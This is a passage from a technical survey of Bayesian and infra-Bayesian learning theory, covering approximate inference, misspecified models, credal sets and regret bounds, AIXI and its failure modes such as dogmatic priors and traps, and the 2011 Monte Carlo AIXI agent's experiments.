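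Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from the posterior instead. They start with one hypothesis and repeatedly propose a small change, accepting changes that raise the posterior weight and sometimes ones that lower it. In the long run, the chain visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior weight. But this can take too long, particularly when the hypotheses are programs. Changing one bit usually ruins a program, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to the right one. Searching for the generator's 128-bit seed is hard in the same way, since a chain that found it quickly would have broken the generator.

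Variational methods replace the search with optimisation. The posterior is the weighting that minimises average log loss plus divergence from the prior. Variational methods minimise the same sum, but only over a restricted family of weightings that is easy to compute with, often those that treat every unknown as independent of the others.

Suppose there are two switches, all four combinations of on and off are equally likely, and the learner observes that exactly one switch is on. The posterior gives each of the two remaining cases a probability of one half. A weighting that treats the switches as independent can't represent this posterior. If it leaves either switch uncertain, it gives some weight to a case that the observation has ruled out, and that case has infinite log loss. The method therefore has to choose one of the two remaining cases arbitrarily and give it all the weight.

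If the learner then looks at the first switch, the exact mixture loses one bit, for a total of two bits over both observations, as the bound allows. The approximation loses nothing if it chose correctly and an infinite number of bits if it didn't. Software usually keeps probabilities above zero, which makes the loss large instead of infinite.

Even a small error can void the guarantee if it occurs at every step. If each approximate prediction gives the actual outcome 1 per cent less probability than the exact mixture would, the extra loss is 0.0145 bits per digit. Over a million digits, this adds up to 14,500 bits, while the mixture bound allows 20 bits for a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million. To keep the bound, a builder would have to shrink the errors as the data accumulate, or prove a new theorem about the approximate algorithm.

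PAC-Bayes is a partial remedy when the examples are independent. Its bound holds for every weighting Q, including a poor approximation of the posterior, and a bad fit raises the limit it places on the error. It gives no guarantee in the switch example, where the loss is unbounded and there is no large set of independent examples.

An approximation that misses the right hypothesis often gives confident predictions, so its failure can be hard to notice. Builders can run a sampler several times from different starting points, and if the predictions differ, at least one run has not converged. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the runs may have missed the same hypothesis. A better test is to run the approximation on a class small enough to compute the exact mixture, then compare their predictions. For larger classes, the builder can generate data from a hypothesis with a known prior weight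 w. On any sequence, the exact mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, so a single larger excess proves that the approximation or the code has departed from Bayes' rule.

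## When no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian mixture can predict poorly even when it is computed exactly, because the mixture bound only compares the learner with the hypotheses on its list. Stronger guarantees usually assume realizability, meaning the true source of the data is on the list. This assumption is reasonable for coin flips, but almost certainly false for a learner that has to model the world it runs in.

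A learner may have no true hypothesis because the world is too large to model exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world does far more computation than any agent inside it. A complete model of the world would also include the learner. David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, notes that this leads to a paradox, since a learner could look up what the model predicts it will do and then do the opposite. The Solomonoff prior has the same problem, because it covers only computable sources, and a world that contained Solomonoff's predictor need not be computable.

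Some theorems allow for hypotheses that are only nearly right by adding a term to the regret that grows with the distance between the world and the learner's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy object that these theorems typically require a hypothesis that is approximately right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail in some regions. For example, a robot's model of a kitchen may be accurate until somebody walks in.

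### Coins against an alternating sequence

Suppose a learner considers every possible coin, with a uniform prior over the biases, and the data are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. After the first 0, the learner gives the next symbol, 1, a probability of 33 per cent. This rises to 40 per cent after 0, 1, 0 and to 49.95 per cent after 999 symbols. The probability it gives the correct next symbol is exactly 50 per cent after any even number of symbols, and is never higher.

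Over the first thousand symbols, the mixture loses 1,005 bits, while the context tree of depth 1, which predicts each symbol from the one before, loses 11.6. Over the next thousand, the mixture loses about 1,000 more and the context tree about one more. The fair coin, the best hypothesis in the class, does hardly better than the mixture.

The learner also becomes confident, with about 95 per cent of its weight on biases between 47 and 53 per cent after a thousand symbols. As with any hypothesis missing from the class, only a predictor outside the class would reveal the problem.

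### Tempering the update

In that example, Bayes' rule settled on the best coin in the class. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), found that it can fail to settle on the best model. They used linear models, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. The models assumed the same amount of noise at every data point, but the amount varied in the data. As the sample grew, the posterior put its weight on models with more and more dimensions instead of settling on a good simple one.

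A smaller example shows how false hypotheses can make the weights unreliable. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20 per cent of the time or 80 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The learner then predicts heads with a probability of 80 per cent. If tails later lead by ten, the odds will be about a million to one in favour of the first hypothesis.

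The remedy is to temper the update by raising each probability to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

new weight ∝ old weight × (probability given to the observation)^η

A rate of 1 gives Bayes' rule. With a rate of 0.1, the odds after 55 heads and 45 tails are only four to one, and the learner assigns heads a probability of 68 per cent. Its expected loss on the next toss is 1.10 bits, compared with 1.32 under Bayes' rule and a minimum of 1.

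If one of the hypotheses is true, however, a learner with a rate of 0.1 needs ten times as much data to reach the same confidence. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore proposed SafeBayes, which learns the rate from the data. It tended to choose small rates when the ordinary posterior failed to concentrate. They called its results on their data quite encouraging.

Tempering only changes how the learner weighs the hypotheses it has. On the alternating sequence, a mixture of coins loses about a bit per symbol at any learning rate.

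### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism changes the hypotheses so that each can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. It belongs to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims to define what it means for an agent to learn and act well, prove that some algorithms do so, and eventually derive safety guarantees from the proofs. Such a theory has to deal with worlds larger than the agent, limited computing time and irreversible mistakes. Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses the first of these problems.

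Its basic object is the credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the robot can only narrow down people's behaviour to a set of distributions, and people may also react to what it did earlier. A credal set can represent all this without assigning a probability to each possible reaction.

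The learner evaluates an action by its worst case. If K is the credal set, it chooses the action a that maximises

min over ν in K of the expected reward of a under ν

Suppose one option pays a sure 0.4, and another pays 1 with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.8. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over this range values the second option at 0.55 and takes it. The worst-case rule values it at 0.3 and takes the sure payoff. Taking the sure payoff loses 0.4 on average if the true probability is 0.8, and gains 0.1 if it is 0.3. The uniform prior looks better if probabilities in the range are about equally common, and the worst-case rule looks better if someone sets the probability after seeing what the learner tends to do.

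People often choose in a similar way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a $100 bet on red less if it is on the second urn, and the same is true for black. No prior can explain this, because the values of the two bets on each urn would have to add up to $100, so the bets on the second urn couldn't both be worth less. A credal set in which the chance of red is between 40 and 60 per cent explains it, since each bet on the second urn is then worth $40.

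Choosing at random can also help when using credal sets. If the learner knows nothing about the second urn, a bet on either red or black is worth nothing in the worst case. Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour guarantees an even chance of winning.

A learner whose credal set contains every distribution over sequences can never learn anything, because after any data the next symbol could still have any probability. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), which uses credal sets in neural networks, discusses this common objection and recommends sets that express near but not complete ignorance. An infra-Bayesian learner avoids the problem by considering many hypotheses, called laws, each of which assigns a credal set to every action. It can then learn which laws fit the data.

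A law may fix every second symbol, for example, and leave the others open. Ordinary Bayesian methods can sometimes find such patterns too. Matolcsi reports a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every digit in an even position is 1 and the other digits follow any pattern, even an uncomputable one. They proved that a version of Solomonoff's predictor, normalised so that its probabilities add up to one, eventually predicts these 1s with probability close to one. Their paper left open whether it also finds the right probability when the digits in even positions are random with a fixed bias.

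### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. A learner that updates this way and follows the worst-case rule can abandon a good plan no matter what it observes.

Suppose a learner holds a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, and it can sell the ticket for 0.4. The ticket is worth 0.5, so the learner plans to keep it. Someone then tosses a second coin, whose bias is completely unknown to the learner, and tells the learner only whether the two coins match. If they match, the first coin shows heads exactly when the second does, so its chance of heads could now be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case the ticket is worth 0, so the learner sells it. The learner also sells if the coins don't match, for the same reason.

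Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording what the plan would have earned if the learner had observed something else. Let q be the second coin's chance of heads. Keeping the ticket earns q/2 from the cases where the coins match and (1 − q)/2 from the others, which totals 0.5 for every q. Selling only after a match earns 0.2 from the first group and (1 − q)/2 from the second, which totals 0.2 in the worst case, when q = 1, so the learner keeps the ticket.

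In general, the learner stores pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale and b an offset. Each pair gives a payoff f the value

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

and the learner uses the lowest value that any pair gives. When an observation arrives, it removes the outcomes that didn't happen from μ and adds their expected payoff under the plan to b. It then rescales the results. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, note that this reduces to Bayes' rule when there is only one pair.

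### Learnability

Researchers use the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case. Murphy knows the learner's policy and can do anything the true law allows, including treating the learner well for a while to mislead it. The learner's regret under a law is the reward that the best policy for that law guarantees, minus the reward the learner gets when Murphy minimizes it. A set of laws is learnable if some way of acting makes the average regret per round approach zero for every law in the set as the learner's lifetime grows.

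Matolcsi gives a proof for bandits, which are problems where each round's outcome depends only on the current action. The learner mostly plays the action with the lowest average loss so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops. The true law limits how high the best action's average loss can go, and if the average loss of the action the learner is mostly playing exceeds that limit, the learner switches. Kosoy proved a similar result for laws with finitely many hidden states. It requires that the learner can always get from any state to any other, which rules out traps (actions whose harm cannot be undone).

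A learner that uses worst-case reasoning can still learn to do better than the worst case. Suppose its laws are that the uncertain arm's chance of paying out is always at least 0.3, at least 0.5 or at least 0.7. If the chance is always 0.8, all three laws are true. Low regret against the third law requires an average payoff of nearly 0.7, so the learner has to stop taking the sure 0.4. Appel and Kosoy state the general property that the learner does about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees, or better.

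The comparison is still weaker than the usual one in adversarial learning, where the learner competes with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker standard partly because an earlier theorem shows that, in some problems with several steps per episode, any learner's regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### What the bounds require

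The 2024 thesis extends the idea to bandits with infinitely many actions. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of trips, but nobody can predict how they divide them between the beach and the cinema. The law fixes the total and leaves the division to Murphy. Her algorithm, IUCB, works as follows:

1. Keep all the laws that the data haven't ruled out.
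2. Find the one that guarantees the highest reward, and play its best action.
3. Repeat that action until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the remaining laws.
4. Remove those laws and return to step 2.

The algorithm therefore assumes the best case about which law holds and the worst case about what happens under that law. Over N rounds, its regret is of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so running it for a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round by a factor of about ten. If the gap between good and bad actions is clear enough, the regret grows only like log N.

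These bounds apply to laws that fix certain averages exactly, as in the traffic example. Laws that only set a limit, such as "at least 0.3", can be much harder to learn when there are many actions. Kosoy constructs a family of laws with D dimensions for which the regret of any algorithm approaches N^((D−3)/(D−1)) as the laws become pure limits. With 21 dimensions this is N^0.9, so a hundred times as many rounds would reduce the average shortfall by a factor of only about 1.6. This restriction is serious because a builder can often truthfully state only a limit.

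Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper covers a much wider range of problems. It adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much regret a learner risks, even when it chooses the best actions, against laws that its observations barely distinguish from its current estimate. If the coefficient shrinks like some power of the estimation error, and the learner can estimate well enough, its regret grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to some power below one. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

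Their estimator works like a betting market. Each law has a bettor who makes money if the law is true and the market's predictions violate it, and another bettor makes money if the market overestimates the rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A true law's bettor cannot win more than this total, which limits how wrong the market can be. With 2^20 laws and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the total error, measured as a squared distance between distributions, is at most 17.6. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of laws, as it does for a Bayesian mixture.

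The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. If the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the error, the upper bound after a million rounds is about 32,000 and the lower bound about 1,000, ignoring constants and the estimation term. For problems with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the new bound is of order H√(S³AT). The earlier one was H²(SAT²)^(1/3), where one factor of H comes from a different scaling of rewards. With ten states and five actions, the new bound is better only after roughly 50 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T.

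In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies prediction when a learner can name several possible labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and none that the true hypothesis rules out. If a driver at a junction can only turn left or right, "left or right" is correct whichever way they turn, but "left, right or reverse" is a mistake. Kosoy proves that, for any hypothesis class, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N predictions is either constant or proportional to √N or N, up to logarithmic factors. For a million predictions, that means a handful of mistakes, about a thousand or about a million.

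### The 2026 implementation

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues reported what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems without states, where no action changes the situation in later rounds. They first gave it a single pair (λμ, b) and the same prior as a Bayesian agent, and the two behaved identically on four ordinary two-armed bandits.

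In the next test, each arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability that could change every round. The probability stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent had a prior concentrated on one combination of these extremes, and some of those priors favoured the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led a Bayesian agent to choose the second arm. The experiment therefore shows only that a Bayesian agent can do worse when its prior is badly chosen.

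The third test was Newcomb's problem. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1. A predictor reads the agent's policy before the agent chooses. The opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer change their contents. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is the optimal policy.

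But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and its model included the predictor's response to each. A Bayesian agent with the same model and planning method would presumably have done as well. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends taking only one box here, though Aryal and colleagues argue it does so for the wrong reason.

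The last test had two arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but assigned no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table chose the action with the highest expected reward.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
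|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

A Bayesian agent that had the wrong prior and explored by Thompson sampling did hardly better, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5 per cent. Thompson sampling means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior.

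The regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, and that each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A Bayesian who knows which arm is better should therefore avoid the better arm if the chance of a risky world is above 4 per cent. Someone with no idea how likely a risky world is would be unlikely to choose a prior as low as 1 per cent, so the infra-Bayesian agent wins only against a Bayesian with an unusually bad prior. The comparison still shows that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't depend on the choice of that prior.

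### Pessimism

Wyeth worries that infra-Bayesian agents are too pessimistic, and the safe worlds in the last experiment support him. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret there was 39.6, which means it chose the worse arm in 99 rounds of a run that seems to have lasted 100. The danger it avoided was much smaller on average. Even a Bayesian agent that pulled the trapped arm in every round of every risky world would add only 9.6 to its average regret, because just one world in a hundred was risky.

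The theory's defenders can answer that the agent treated safe and risky worlds as a single law. If the safe world were a separate law, low regret against it would require the agent to try the better arm eventually. This is a good answer for long lifetimes. But judging by the figures, a catastrophe happened on about 1 per cent of pulls, so the agent would need about 300 pulls to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and a run lasted only about 100.

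### How much do the guarantees rule out?

Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism to see what it could prove about worlds outside the learner's hypothesis class. He concluded that the general guarantees were still "pretty weak", although he thought they might be a step in the right direction.

His main example is a policy with a built-in failure. Suppose action A incurs no loss, action B incurs a loss of 0.1 per round, and neither affects what the learner observes. The learner chooses B for as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, and then switches to A forever. If its hypothesis class contains only coins, its regret is tiny, because a coin produces this pattern for only about two rounds on average. But if the observations always alternate, the learner chooses B forever. A learner can therefore have low regret under every hypothesis in its class and still behave foolishly when none of them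 is true.

Credal sets alone don't fix this. Suppose that observing a 1 also adds 1 to the learner's loss. Under a law that doesn't constrain the observations, Murphy maximizes the loss by showing a 1 every round. Alternating the observations would trigger B, but the learner would lose only 0.6 per round. The failure doesn't raise the worst-case loss, so the guarantee allows it.

A law that describes most of a pattern can be enough, however. Matolcsi considers a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position, that is, every position not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. No finite-state hypothesis generates this sequence, but a simple law can require a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leave the rest open. Under this law, Murphy can show a 1 at 66.7 per cent of positions. If he shows the square-free sequence instead, only 60.8 per cent of positions have a 1, but a learner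 that responds with B loses another 0.1 per round, for a total of 0.708. This is more than 0.667, so a learner with low regret against this law cannot keep responding with B. This seems to be the best argument for infra-Bayesianism in the debate, because the learner gets a guarantee about a sequence that none of its laws fully describes.

It is still unknown whether a manageable set of laws could do this for the real world. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects everything it doesn't understand to go badly. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick and still avoids the stove. But when it then finds a coin in its pocket, so much unexplained good luck fits none of its laws, and it is no longer guaranteed to avoid the stove.

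One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit the average damage from everything unexplained. Matolcsi doubts that this can work. If a law limits the average over a fixed number of rounds, a longer run of bad luck can refute it. If it limits the average over the agent's whole life, it depends on how long the agent lives, and such laws can be unlearnable. For example, suppose a stove turns things to gold after it has burned the agent for half the agent's lifetime. The agent can only test this by spending half its life being burned.

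A defender of the theory replied in the comments that touching the stove is exploration, which any learner needs. They also expect that some prior is both rich and tractable, since deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring and already knew that the stove burns. He found it odd that a change in the weather could cancel the guarantee.

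The defender agreed that the regret bound alone doesn't forbid touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would touch it only if some plausible law made it worthwhile. To rule out the behaviour formally, they proposed that the learner should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. They soon withdrew the proposal because two laws can be true at once without any policy being optimal for both. The defender tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

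## Adding actions to a Bayesian predictor

A predictor's output doesn't affect what it observes next, but an agent's actions affect both its observations and its rewards. The standard Bayesian model of such an agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It combines a Solomonoff-style prior with a rule for choosing actions, both of which need unlimited computing power.

### The decision rule

In every round, AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. It looks m rounds past the current one. In the form that Veness and colleagues give, its action at time t is

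arg max over aₜ, sum over oₜrₜ, … , max over aₜ₊ₘ, sum over oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ of [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × (sum of 2^−length(q) over all programs q that fit)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- The sum over programs is the prediction. A program fits if, given the past actions and the proposed ones, it prints exactly the past observations and rewards, followed by the imagined future ones. Programs that got the past wrong drop out.
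- The square bracket is the total reward in that imagined future.
- Each "sum over or" averages over the ways the world might respond, using the programs' weights.
- Each "max" picks the best action at a later point, given everything the agent would have seen by then.
- The "arg max" picks the action to take now.

Because the rule alternates maxima and sums, it assigns a value to information. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a probability of 40 per cent to its always giving 1. With one round left, the second lever is worth 0.4, so the agent pulls the first. With two rounds left, starting with the second lever is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, because the agent can switch to the first if it gets nothing. Pulling the first lever twice is worth only 1, so the agent tries the second without a separate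 instruction to explore.

The mixture's guarantee as a predictor still holds when actions are added. Veness and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of actions, the mixture's expected squared errors sum to at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. If w is one in a thousand, the bound is 6.9. But the theorem covers only predictions about the results of actions the agent takes. It doesn't limit the errors in predictions about other actions, which the agent also uses to choose what to do.

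### A better option left untried

When the agent looks N rounds ahead, it tries the second lever only if its probability of the good case is above 1/(N + 1). If it always looks ten rounds ahead and starts with a probability of 5 per cent, it pulls the first lever. That pull reveals nothing about the second lever, so the agent's beliefs don't change and it keeps pulling the first lever forever. If the second lever was good, the agent misses out on 500 units of reward in a thousand rounds.

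Looking 20 rounds ahead would help here, because it lowers the threshold to just below 5 per cent. An agent that looks infinitely far ahead but discounts rewards by a tenth per round has the same threshold as the one that looks ten rounds ahead. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) cites a 2010 proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI in general explores too little to become optimal even in the long run.

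If the good case really has a probability of 5 per cent, the agent is right to leave the untried lever alone over ten rounds. But if the 5 per cent is wrong, the agent will never correct it, because it never pulls that lever. It predicts the first lever's payoff correctly every time, so a builder who watches only the log loss will see a perfect score. Better signs of the problem are a posterior weight that hasn't moved since the start and an action with a count of zero.

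### A prior that fixes behaviour for good

A strange reference machine costs a predictor a fixed number of bits. For an agent the cost can be permanent, as Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their construction works for any policy that a program can carry out, however silly:

1. Define a world that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture expects for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, the world pays nothing forever.
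2. Give this world a prior weight of 1/2.
3. Give the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

The result is still a universal prior, since every environment keeps some weight. Let ε be 0.01, and scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1. If the agent departs from the policy, it can get reward only under the ordinary mixture, which adds at most 0.005 to its expected reward. If it follows the policy, its future is the same under both parts, and its expected reward is 0.505 times whatever the policy earns. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than about 1 per cent of the maximum.

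Experience never leads the agent to disobey, because both parts of the prior give the same probabilities to everything it sees while it obeys, so their relative weights never change. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. Leike later adapted the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself, by adding a heavily weighted copy of each environment that differs only in punishing disobedience.

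Leike and Hutter also show that if the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy is optimal under some universal prior. So we can infer almost nothing about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it is "Bayes-optimal with a universal prior" unless we also know which prior it uses. The choice of reference machine, which a builder of predictors can treat as a nuisance, therefore seems to be one of the main design decisions in an agent.

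A builder can't detect the problem from the agent's predictions, because they exactly match those of an agent with an ordinary prior. The builder has to query the model about actions the agent has never taken. If it predicts disaster for all of them without supporting evidence, the prior is the likely cause. The builder can also test for the problem by rerunning the agent with a different reference machine.

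### Traps

Exploration can fix both failures, but only if mistakes are reversible. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, going left on the first move brings a reward of 1 in every later round, and going right brings 0 forever. In the other, left and right are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first move.

No learner can have low regret in both worlds. If an agent goes left with probability p, it earns on average a fraction p of the maximum reward in one world and 1 − p in the other, and the smaller of these can't exceed a half. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does running for more rounds, because the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

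A prior helps only if it happens to favour the right world or if somebody had a reason for choosing it. People who have never fallen off a cliff still usually avoid the edge because they have seen other things fall. An agent needs the same kind of generalisation from harmless cases to fatal ones, and the regret bounds in learning theory don't supply it.

An agent can identify a trap only after entering it. It can then tell which world it is in and predict its zero rewards perfectly. In a simulator, a builder can swap the labels and run the agent again. If the agent does well with one labelling and terribly with the other, its success came from its prior.

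### What the repairs guarantee

In the version of Thompson sampling that Aslanides and colleagues survey, the agent sticks with each hypothesis it draws for an *effective horizon*, a period long enough to include all but a small fraction of the total discounted reward. If each round's reward counts 1 per cent less than the previous round's, covering 99 per cent of the total takes 459 rounds. Sticking with one hypothesis for that long lets the agent finish plans whose rewards come late.

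The agent with a 5 per cent belief in the second lever would now pull it after about 20 draws on average, and would have a more than 99 per cent chance of pulling it within 100. Thompson sampling can also escape the dogmatic prior above, because about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary mixture.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When the agent could expect to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time, it explores for one effective horizon. It measures learning by how much its uncertainty about the hypotheses shrinks, which is safer than rewarding it for surprise. Each toss of a fair coin produces one bit of surprise, so an agent that seeks surprise could watch a coin-tossing machine forever, even after it knows that the coins are fair and has nothing left to learn from them.

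Aslanides and colleagues report that both methods are *weakly asymptotically optimal*. At each step, the agent's policy may earn less future reward than the best possible policy would from the same position. Averaged over time, this gap goes to zero. They call this the only non-trivial, non-subjective standard of optimality yet known for general environments.

The phrase "from the agent's current position" makes the standard much weaker than it sounds. In the two-world case, every policy earns the same after the first move, so the gap is zero even for an agent that has lost everything. The guarantee also puts no limit on how long the agent can take to meet the standard. Exploration makes traps more dangerous. Suppose an agent assigns a 1 per cent probability to the hypothesis that jumping off a cliff brings a great reward, and can test it only by jumping. With Thompson sampling, it has a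 63 per cent chance of jumping within its first 100 draws.

The other repair is to exclude traps from the hypothesis class. Veness and colleagues consider environments in which the next observation and reward depend on a limited number of past rounds, and in which the agent can always get back to any situation. For a countable set of such environments, a Bayesian agent that lives long enough earns an average reward arbitrarily close to the best possible. This strong guarantee applies to board games and mazes that restart, but not to environments where the agent can make a mistake it can't recover from, such as falling off a cliff.

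### The 2011 agent

Veness and colleagues built the first practical agent that approximates AIXI directly. They replaced the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, and the exhaustive search through possible futures with random simulation.

The learning component keeps a set of context trees that predict the observation and reward one bit at a time. The trees use past actions as context but don't predict them, because the agent chooses them.

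The planning component is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Even for a small maze with four actions, 16 observations and eight rounds of lookahead, there are about 280 trillion possible futures without counting the rewards. The agent samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them:

1. Start from the present and move down a tree of imagined futures. At each choice, take the action with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for actions that the search has rarely tried.
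2. Draw each observation and reward from the context trees, updating them as if the imagined events had happened.
3. On reaching a future that isn't in the tree yet, add it, then act at random until the horizon.
4. Credit the rewards to every choice along the path, restore the context trees and start again.
5. When time runs out, take the action with the best estimated reward.

With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values AIXI's rule would give if it used the context trees instead of all programs. But the agent could handle horizons of only 2 to 12 rounds, short enough to cause the kind of failure in the two-lever example, so the team forced it to explore by taking some actions at random. In Tiger, one of the test games, 99 per cent of its actions were random at first, falling to about 8 per cent after 25,000 rounds.

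The tests covered eight small problems. In Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Listening correctly locates the tiger 85 per cent of the time. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for finding the gold and −100 for finding the tiger. Opening a door after a single report earns −6.5 on average, but opening it after two reports that agree earns 6.7, so a good agent listens more than once. In Extended Tiger, the gold is worth 30, but the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door.

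The table lists the experience and computation the agent needed for near-optimal play. The scores are average rewards per round with exploration switched off. The last column is for the same learned model with a simpler planner, which simulates random futures after each possible first action but doesn't build a tree.

| Problem | Rounds of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Agent's score | Simpler planner |
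|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
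| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The most interesting result is in rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent plays at random except that it repeats rock after winning with it. The best possible average is 0.25, which requires playing scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then playing paper. The agent's score implies that it had learned to lose on purpose. In Extended Tiger, the simpler planner's −0.97 is close to what an agent would get by listening forever, so that problem needs a plan of several steps.

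The main drawback was how much experience the agent needed. Kuhn poker has only three cards and two actions, but the agent needed five million rounds to approach the best possible average of 1/18.

Veness and colleagues also compared the agent with two earlier algorithms that learn a model of their surroundings. U-Tree splits the history into states when a statistical test suggests that splitting would improve its predictions of reward. Active-LZ builds its contexts with a method related to Lempel-Ziv compression. The new agent matched or beat both on every problem where they ran. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it couldn't run noughts and crosses because it has to list every possible observation in every round. The comparison has some limits because the team wrote its own version of U-Tree and chose its own agent's context depth, horizon and exploration rate separately for each problem.

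A harder test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent senses only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought the agent could not realistically handle real images or sound, because its context trees would need too much experience.

### Few successors

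Six years later, Aslanides and colleagues wrote that their experiments and those of 2011 were the only non-trivial ones on AIXI. They released AIXIjs, an open-source program that runs AIXI and several variants in small grid worlds, mainly so that people could study how the agents differ. AIXIjs uses the 2011 planner but much narrower models. A Bayesian mixture over every 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile would need about 70 billion weights. One of their models therefore fixes the layout and leaves only the reward's location uncertain, so a 6 × 6 grid needs 36 weights. Another keeps separate beliefs about each tile.

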